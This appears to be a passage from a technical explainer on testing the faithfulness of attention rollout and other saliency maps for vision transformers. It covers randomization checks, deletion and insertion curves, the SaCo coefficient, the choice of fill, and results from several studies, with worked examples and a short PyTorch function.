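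At the final stage, nearly even attention gives all patches nearly the same score. A rank correlation or a comparison of rescaled maps would depend only on the tiny differences between those scores. It is better to compare the maps before rescaling, for example by summing the absolute differences between their scores.

### Results for transformers

Several papers have run randomization tests on vision transformers, usually to support a new kind of map. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomized the linear layers of the attention modules in DeiT-Small, starting from the top block and computing maps after blocks 3, 6, 9 and 12. The method's maps degraded, but the only evidence is example pictures. This is a weakness because Adebayo and colleagues found that judging maps by eye can be misleading.

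*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) instead used correlations to compare the maps from HiT, a modified vision transformer, before and after randomization. The similarity was low, which shows that the maps depend on the weights. The paper also takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which goes too far, because a map could depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

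*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers chosen at random and defines the change in a map as one minus the absolute correlation with the original, so a map with all its scores reversed counts as unchanged. For rollout, the choice of layers would also matter a lot, since early layers affect every later attention matrix. The paper also shuffles the image's pixels to see whether the map changes, which is a useful second check.

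None of these results is for rollout. The closest evidence comes from Biccari and colleagues, who compared trained age-prediction models with randomly initialized ones. They summed the absolute differences between the average row of the rollout and a uniform row. The total was between 0.13 and 0.16 for trained models, depending on depth, and 0.018 for random ones at every depth. The distance between the trained and random average rows was also about 0.15, but this adds little because the random rows were almost uniform.

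So training does affect these rollouts, and its effect is fairly consistent, with rank correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.80 between models trained from different random starting weights. It is less clear whether the profile reflects what the predictions depend on. Over all 72 measurements, the rollout ranking had almost no correlation with a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values. The two rankings agreed better at the top, sharing on average three to five of the six highest measurements, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. Biccari and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't establish whether the rankings matter for prediction. The comparison also uses averages over many people, and a map for a single input could behave differently.

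### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the images. If an image contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, an untrained network may respond to any pen stroke, so its map highlights the digit. A correct map of the trained network highlights the digit too, so the two maps can be similar even when the explanation method works correctly.

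They designed tasks to separate the two cases, in which the correct map should differ from that of an untrained network. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image joined two small photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks on these tasks, and it highlighted the photo that determined the label. It had failed the original test partly because of the images used.

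This objection also applies to vision transformers, since most ImageNet photos show one centred object. The two-object photos from the class test would help here too. If the model has learned to use only one of the objects, a good map should highlight that object more than the other, unlike a map from random weights.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the similarity score to rank methods. They found that guided backpropagation and several kinds of LRP did worse than plain gradients in the randomization test but much better in tests that hid parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction. They give two reasons for this.

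Two maps of independent random numbers have almost no similarity, so a method that ignored the model and returned fresh noise each time would get nearly the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM. Gradients of deep networks can be very noisy, so a low similarity can mean either that a map is sensitive to the weights or that it is mostly noise.

The second reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves part of the computation intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, no choice of upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomization. Residual connections preserve even more of the computation. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the end of ResNet-34, a convolutional network with such connections, the class scores still correlated with the original ones. The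 LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the model's output had changed little. Transformers have two residual connections in every block, so the same caution applies. Binder and colleagues suggest that randomizing from the bottom up may be more meaningful, because it removes the features that would otherwise survive.

Rollout maps are smooth and never negative, so they don't benefit from noise as gradient maps do, and they can compare badly with a noisy gradient map for that reason alone. But at the first stage of the test, an unchanged output can't explain why the rollout map stays the same. Randomizing the classifier does change the output, and the map stays the same only because rollout doesn't use the classifier.

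### Repairing the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix these problems with two new versions of the test. The smooth version averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomizes from the bottom up. This removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains part of the original differences but apparently not most of them.

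The efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the scores of each map into bins, calculates the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram (a measure of how evenly the scores fill the bins), and compares the trained model with a fully randomized one:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

A positive result counts as good because a random model is expected to produce a more disordered map. The method rankings changed a lot between the original and this version, and guided backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient methods that had ranked above it. A map of pure random numbers usually ranked low, as it should, but in some settings it narrowly beat a real method.

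The efficient version could give misleading scores for rollout, because random weights make the patch scores nearly equal. If the bins have a fixed width, almost all the patch scores fall in one bin, the entropy drops to about zero, and the result is close to −1, the worst possible score, even though the map has changed completely. If the bins are scaled to each map's range, tiny differences spread the patch scores across them, and the result may be positive. Anyone using this version on rollout should therefore report how they chose the bins.

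### What a pass or a failure allows one to conclude

Binder and colleagues recommend using the original test only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects the map at all. Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested passed this check, so it does little to help choose between methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also treats passing as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative.

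A failure is more useful, provided that the model's output did change and the images allowed for a different map. It shows that the map can't answer questions about the weights that don't affect it. For instance, suppose someone trains two classifiers on the [CLS] token of a frozen DINOv2 model, one for the species of a bird and one for whether the photo shows land or water. The classifiers may use completely different information, but rollout gives the same map for both. It would also give that map for a third classifier trained on shuffled labels. Rollout can still show how attention could have carried information to [CLS] in this model, but it can't help explain why one of the classifiers made a mistake.

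## Testing faithfulness by removing patches or tokens

Most papers use the deletion test to check how well a map ranks the patches. The test works for any method because it needs only the finished map. But papers run it in different ways, and some of these differences can change which method scores best.

### A protocol for testing a map

A reasonable version for a ViT with 196 patches goes like this:

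1. Take at least a few hundred images. For each one, note the class that the model predicts and use that class throughout.
2. Remove the patches in steps of 5% or less, highest scores first, until none are left. Record the model's probability for the class after each step.
3. Take the area under the probability curve, then repeat with the lowest scores first.
4. Repeat the test with at least two ways of removing a patch, such as a black fill and a blurred copy of the image.
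5. Run the same test on a random order, on last-layer attention and on a black-box method such as RISE.

*Saliency-R1* (2026), which tests maps for an image-text model, measures the output only after removing 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. Smaller steps take more forward passes but show more precisely where the output drops.

Many papers record accuracy instead of probability. Accuracy changes only when another class becomes more probable than the original one, so a fall in the original class's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 usually leaves it unchanged. Accuracy therefore has to be measured over many images, while a probability curve is informative even for one.

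The random-order baseline shows what score a map with no information would get, and the last-layer attention baseline shows whether combining the layers has helped. The RISE baseline gives an idea of how much better a map could do. RISE applies thousands of random masks to the image, one at a time, records the model's confidence for each, and averages the masks, weighting each by that confidence. It uses no attention weights or gradients, but it needs one forward pass per mask.

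It is also worth rerunning the baselines instead of copying published scores. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated a 2024 study that tested maps on images with small, deliberately misleading changes. Their Grad-CAM maps had an overlap of 0.42 with the true object masks, compared with 0.58 in the original study. They didn't have the original authors' latest code, which may explain the gap.

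### A short curve

Suppose a model gives an image a probability of 0.90, and the test removes a fifth of the patches at a time.

| Order of removal | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.245 |
| Random | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| Lowest scores first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.705 |

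The area is the area under straight lines joining the points, so the first and last values get half weight. For the first row, this is 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025) = 0.245.

Reading the last row from right to left gives the curve for the insertion test, because removing the lowest-scoring 80% leaves the same image as restoring the highest-scoring 20% to a blank one. *READ* (2026), a study of video models, leaves out the lowest-first test for this reason. The two tests differ only if they use different fills or measures.

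Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives a single score, here 0.705 − 0.245 = 0.46. A random order scores zero on average, so a negative score is worse than chance.

Papers differ in how they compute the area. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) averages the values after each removal and leaves out the starting value, which would give 0.16 for the first row instead of 0.245. With 196 steps, the two formulas would differ by only about 0.002. *Saliency-R1* rescales its measure so that the blank image scores 0 and the original scores 1. On that scale, the 0.40 in the first row becomes (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.41.

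This function computes the deletion area for one image:

```python
@torch.no_grad()
def deletion_area(model, image, heatmap, fill, target, steps=20):
    order = heatmap.flatten().argsort(descending=True)   # False: lowest scores first
    probs = []
    for k in range(steps + 1):
        keep = torch.ones(196)
        keep[order[:round(196 * k / steps)]] = 0
        keep = keep.reshape(1, 1, 14, 14).repeat_interleave(16, 2).repeat_interleave(16, 3)
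        x = keep * image + (1 - keep) * fill
        probs.append(model(x).softmax(-1)[0, target])
    return torch.trapezoid(torch.stack(probs), dx=1 / steps)
```

If the code has normalized the image by subtracting the dataset's mean colour, filling a patch with zeros gives it that mean colour, usually a grey, instead of black. Two papers that both report a "zero fill" may therefore have run different tests.

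### The wafer audit

In May 2026, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* ran most of this protocol on wafer maps, small images that mark each chip on a silicon disc as working or faulty. The models sort these maps into nine classes, such as a ring of faults at the edge. The ViT-Tiny cuts each 64 by 64 map into 256 patches. The researchers trained it three times from different random starting weights and tested 198 maps each time. They used 20 steps and set removed pixels to zero, the value of the background outside the wafer.

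| Map for ViT-Tiny | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 |
| Rollout | 0.211 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 |
| Random order | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |

The figures for rollout and last-layer attention are averages over the three trained models. The other figures come from one model, on which rollout scored 0.221. Across the three models, rollout ranged from 0.188 to 0.223 and last-layer attention from 0.340 to 0.401. Combining the layers therefore clearly helped here. Removing the top 10% of pixels in the rollout map lowered the probability by 0.49 on average.

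Grad-CAM's score of 0.492 may result from the study applying it to the last transformer layer. ViT-Tiny's classifier receives only the final state of [CLS], so the class score has zero gradient with respect to every patch token leaving that layer, and a Grad-CAM map built from those gradients is blank. The study does show a blank Grad-CAM map for this model. If the maps were blank for every image, 0.492 is the score of an arbitrary order, and we can infer little from it about Grad-CAM at an earlier layer.

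RISE's random masks also set pixels to zero, so it measures the effect of almost the same operation that the test applies. This gives it an advantage specific to this test, but it is still a useful reference because it shows that rollout's ranking was far from the best possible.

The audit also compared rollout on ViT-Tiny with Grad-CAM on three other models. The next table shows deletion areas for one training run of each model, with two fills and a second dataset, MVTec, of photos of manufactured objects.

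| Model and map | Wafers, zero fill | Wafers, blur fill | MVTec, zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

The researchers take the first column as evidence that a map is more faithful when it is computed from operations the model itself uses, such as attention. They rule out the possibility that ViT-Tiny's rollout map scored well only because ViT-Tiny is a weaker classifier. On the 140 wafers that all four models classified correctly, rollout still scored 0.216 and the other maps scored between 0.45 and 0.55.

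But Grad-CAM on ResNet18 and DenseNet121 was no better than a random order (0.498 and 0.508), so rollout's lead over it only weakly supports the idea. Resolution may explain part of that lead. In Swin-Tiny, the Grad-CAM map for a wafer has only 2 by 2 cells, too coarse to pick out a small cluster of faults.

With a blur fill, the two transformers swap places in the ranking with the two convolutional networks. The researchers suggest that blurring a compact cluster of faults spreads it into the gap instead of removing it. If so, the test would penalize a map that finds the cluster precisely. They didn't test a random order with this fill, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.693 is better than chance.

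On MVTec, where the models only had to decide whether an object was defective, rollout had its worst score of the four. It did better than last-layer attention on the same model (0.857) but worse than RISE (0.656). RISE did very badly on the other models, though, with a score of 0.938 on DenseNet121. The audit suggests that pretraining on ordinary photos left the attention matrices poorly matched to this task.

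A simpler possible explanation is that the classifier probably treats a blank patch on a metal nut as a defect, so the test adds evidence for the class when it should remove it. A deletion area of 0.938 means that the model assigned the defective class an average probability of 94% over the whole process of erasing the images. This would also explain why RISE failed, since it can't distinguish good masks from bad ones when the model's confidence is nearly constant.

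### The salience-guided coefficient

The deletion test removes the lowest-ranked patches last, when the predicted probability has little further to fall. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the probability by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by a gradient-based map, raw attention or random scores. The rest of the curve could therefore differ little between the three.

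Their alternative, the salience-guided coefficient (SaCo), removes one group of pixels at a time and puts it back before removing the next. It also uses the sizes of the scores, not just their order. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the pixels by score and divide them into K groups of equal size, usually 10. Let s_i be the total score of group i.
2. Replace each group on its own with the image's mean colour and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls.
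3. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score also causes at least as large a fall, add the difference between their scores. Otherwise, subtract it.
4. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences.

The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05. The first two groups are in the wrong order, so that pair subtracts 0.3. The other two pairs are in the right order and add 0.5 and 0.2. The coefficient is (−0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 1.0 = 0.4.

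Wu and colleagues averaged the coefficient over three vision transformers on ImageNet.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout (2021 rule) | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Gradients with LRP weights | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| LRP down to the input | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
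| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |

Random scores came out close to zero, as they should, whereas on the older measures they sometimes beat partial LRP and the method that combines gradients with LRP weights. With 10 groups, rollout's coefficient means that about 62% of the total score difference was in the right direction, compared with 73% for gradient-weighted rollout and 50% for chance.

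Adding gradients to last-layer attention raised the coefficient from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining the layers without gradients raised it only to 0.245.

The near-zero result for CP-LRP conflicts with the pixel-removal tests in which it beat rollout on ViT-B/16. The shape of the groups may explain this. LRP scores every pixel separately, so each group can consist of pixels scattered over the whole image. Removing any one group leaves the object recognizable, so the effects differ little between groups. Rollout's groups are connected regions, which makes their effects easier to tell apart.

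The coefficient has other weaknesses. A pair counts in full even if the two effects differ by only 0.001, so noise can determine how it counts. Squaring all the scores would preserve their ranking but could change the coefficient. The coefficient also depends on the number of groups, as the table shows, although gradient-weighted rollout beats plain rollout in all three columns.

### Breast scans and foot ulcers

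*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) tested maps on a classifier for breast MRI scans. The model processes each scan slice by slice with a vision transformer and decides between no lesion, a benign lesion and a malignant one. Its accuracy is only moderate, at 57% on 116 test scans.

They compared attention masking with three ways of filling in the removed patches. Masking blocks those patches inside the attention calculation, so no other token can attend to them. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

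| Method | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

When removed patches are filled with black, every method scores about the same as removing patches in random order. The "black" value was ten standard deviations below the mean, outside the range of the test scans. All the scores with this fill are close to one-third, the chance level for three classes, so the first few black patches probably destroyed the prediction wherever they were. When patches are removed by attention masking instead, the same maps give clearly different results from a random order.

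The study reports rollout results only with attention masking. Rollout scored 0.413, clearly better than random but no better than last-layer attention at 0.407. Insertion scores followed the same pattern, at 0.565 for rollout, 0.562 for last-layer attention and 0.505 for a random order.

Poolpol and colleagues then tested how much of the gradient methods' lead comes from class information. They averaged each method's maps over the three classes to remove this information. Gradient-weighted rollout worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, level with plain rollout, and Grad-CAM worsened to 0.475. This suggests that most of the lead comes from class information. However, the averaged versions also used absolute gradients instead of dropping the negative ones, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

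Rollout did much worse in a model that outlines diabetic foot ulcers. In *TransUNet-GradCAM*, Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025) subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score for 200 photos. Rollout scored −0.069 and Grad-CAM −0.116. Higher scores are usually considered better, and a random order would score about zero, so both maps ranked the image regions worse than chance. The researchers instead treat values closer to zero as better, which would make a random order almost perfect, and conclude that rollout is significantly more faithful (p = 0.038).

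The architecture makes this less surprising. The model has a six-layer transformer between a convolutional encoder and decoder, but other connections bypass the transformer and carry image details directly from the encoder to the decoder. Rollout can't account for those connections. When Asare and colleagues retrained the model without the transformer, its outlines were just as accurate, so the attention matrices may have had little effect on the output.

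### The fill is part of the question

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they remove a patch. For example, a linear model with the output 3x₁ + x₂ might receive the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ matters more. If the dataset averages are 0 and 4, replacing x₁ with its average lowers the output by 3, and replacing x₂ with its average lowers it by 1, so x₁ matters more. Both answers are correct, but the first measures each input's importance relative to zero and the second relative to its average.

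Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that the way a test fills in removed inputs affects which method can score best. For a linear model with a zero fill, gradient × input gives the best possible deletion score. If the test adds random noise to the removed inputs instead, plain gradients are best. They also tried 11 fills on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and the deletion rankings varied a lot between fills.

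Schinagl and colleagues average their results over black, grey and blurred fills. This reduces the influence of any one fill but can hide a reversal like the one in the wafer audit, so reporting each fill separately is more informative.

A blank fill isn't neutral for the model either. Picard and colleagues found that the models confidently predicted some class for most images that consisted entirely of fill. Filling the gap with realistic content can instead restore the evidence that was removed. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator will replace the removed snow with more snow, and the snow will wrongly appear not to matter.

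### Images unlike the training data

A photo with half its patches blacked out is unlike anything in the training set, so if the prediction changes, the model may have lost evidence or may be handling a strange image badly. Picard and colleagues measured strangeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the model's feature space. Ways of filling the patches that removed more information generally produced stranger images.

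Insertion depends more than deletion on images outside the training distribution because it starts from a blank image. On average, such images contributed about 80% of the insertion score, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to the original. Insertion rankings were more stable across fills, but Picard and colleagues think this is because insertion gives higher scores to maps that quickly make the image look normal again.

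The early part of the deletion curve is therefore the most reliable. In the MRI study, scores over the first 30% of removals followed the same pattern as over the full range: 0.144 for rollout, 0.138 for last-layer attention, 0.110 for gradient-weighted rollout and 0.173 for a random order.

Vision transformers can process an image with some patches missing, which avoids having to choose a colour for the gaps. *READ* similarly runs video models on only the remaining tokens, and also includes a test that fills the gaps with the video's mean. An incomplete set of patches may still be unusual for a model trained only on complete images.

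Another solution is to retrain the model on images with the patches removed, so that such images no longer differ from its training data. Poolpol and colleagues cite a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, who did this and found that several methods performed close to random. But the retrained model is a different model and can learn to use patches that the original ignored.

### Redundant patches

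Suppose a model recognizes a car whenever at least one of its two wheels is visible, and each wheel fills one patch. One map ranks the wheels first and second, while another ranks one wheel first and the other last.

In the deletion test, the model's confidence falls after two patches are removed with the first map, but only at the very end with the second. Insertion gives both maps the same perfect score, because restoring one wheel is enough to recover the model's confidence.

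SaCo works poorly if each group is a single patch. Removing either wheel alone changes nothing, so every patch has the same effect. The rule counts ties as correct, so any map would score 1, even a random one. In a real model, tiny differences in effect would determine how each pair is scored.

Objects in photos usually cover many patches with similar evidence, so this is probably common. It is a good reason to run deletion in both directions and not to rely on a test that removes one group at a time.

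### Overlap and stability are different properties

Some results conflict because they measure a map's overlap with the true region, which indicates plausibility rather than faithfulness. On MVTec, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four maps but the best overlap with the true defects, at 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other models. In the foot-ulcer study, 87% of Grad-CAM's total score fell inside the wound, compared with 10% for rollout, yet Grad-CAM had the more negative removal score. Neither study justifies using overlap in place of deletion.

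Stability is also easy to confuse with faithfulness. The 2024 study that Kurek and colleagues repeated calls a vision transformer "faithful" if its highest-scoring patches and its prediction stay nearly the same when the input changes slightly. Kurek and colleagues object that this describes robustness, and the wafer audit supports their objection. In the audit, Grad-CAM maps for DenseNet121 did no better than random on the deletion test, yet their average similarity after small rotations, shifts and added noise was 0.89, slightly above rollout's 0.85.

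### Comparisons that hold up

The most reliable comparisons use the same model, images and fill for every method. The table lists those that include rollout. The first three rows show deletion areas, where lower is better, and the last shows SaCo, where higher is better.

| Data and removal method | Random order | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient-weighted rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, zero fill | 0.480 | 0.367 | 0.211 | – |
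| MVTec, zero fill | – | 0.857 | 0.770 | – |
| Breast MRI, attention masking | 0.512 | 0.407 | 0.413 | 0.336 |
| ImageNet, mean fill (SaCo) | about 0 | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.456 |

Rollout beats a random order in all three rows that include that comparison, each with a different way of removing patches. This is good evidence that rollout contains information about what these classifiers use. The foot-ulcer model is an exception, but most of its relevant computation may bypass the transformer.

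Rollout's advantage over last-layer attention is less general. It does better on wafers, MVTec and ImageNet but not on the MRI scans, and it did worse on all four OpenCLIP models in the earlier deletion tests. Whether multiplying attention across layers helps seems to depend on the model, so it needs testing each time.

Gradient-weighted rollout beats plain rollout in both rows that include it, as it did in the 2021 ImageNet tests. The MRI study suggests that much of this lead comes from using class information. That information helps explain a particular prediction, but the lead doesn't show that gradients trace the flow of information better.

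Grad-CAM's ranking varies between tests. It ties for first on the MRI scans, falls below rollout on SaCo and does no better than chance on the wafer ViT. Its results are hard to use unless the study specifies the layer and the formula.

Comparisons between models are not very reliable, because each model responds differently to blank patches. In the wafer audit, the ranking of transformers and convolutional networks changed with both the fill and the dataset.

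An excellent deletion score isn't evidence that a map follows the model's internal routes. Schinagl and colleagues trained a separate network to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion. It produces them from the image and the class, without reading the classifier's attention matrices. On ViT-B/16, its insertion area exceeded its deletion area by 0.473, compared with 0.400 for LeGrad and 0.212 for Grad-CAM. Three further training steps on each test image raised the difference to 0.527.
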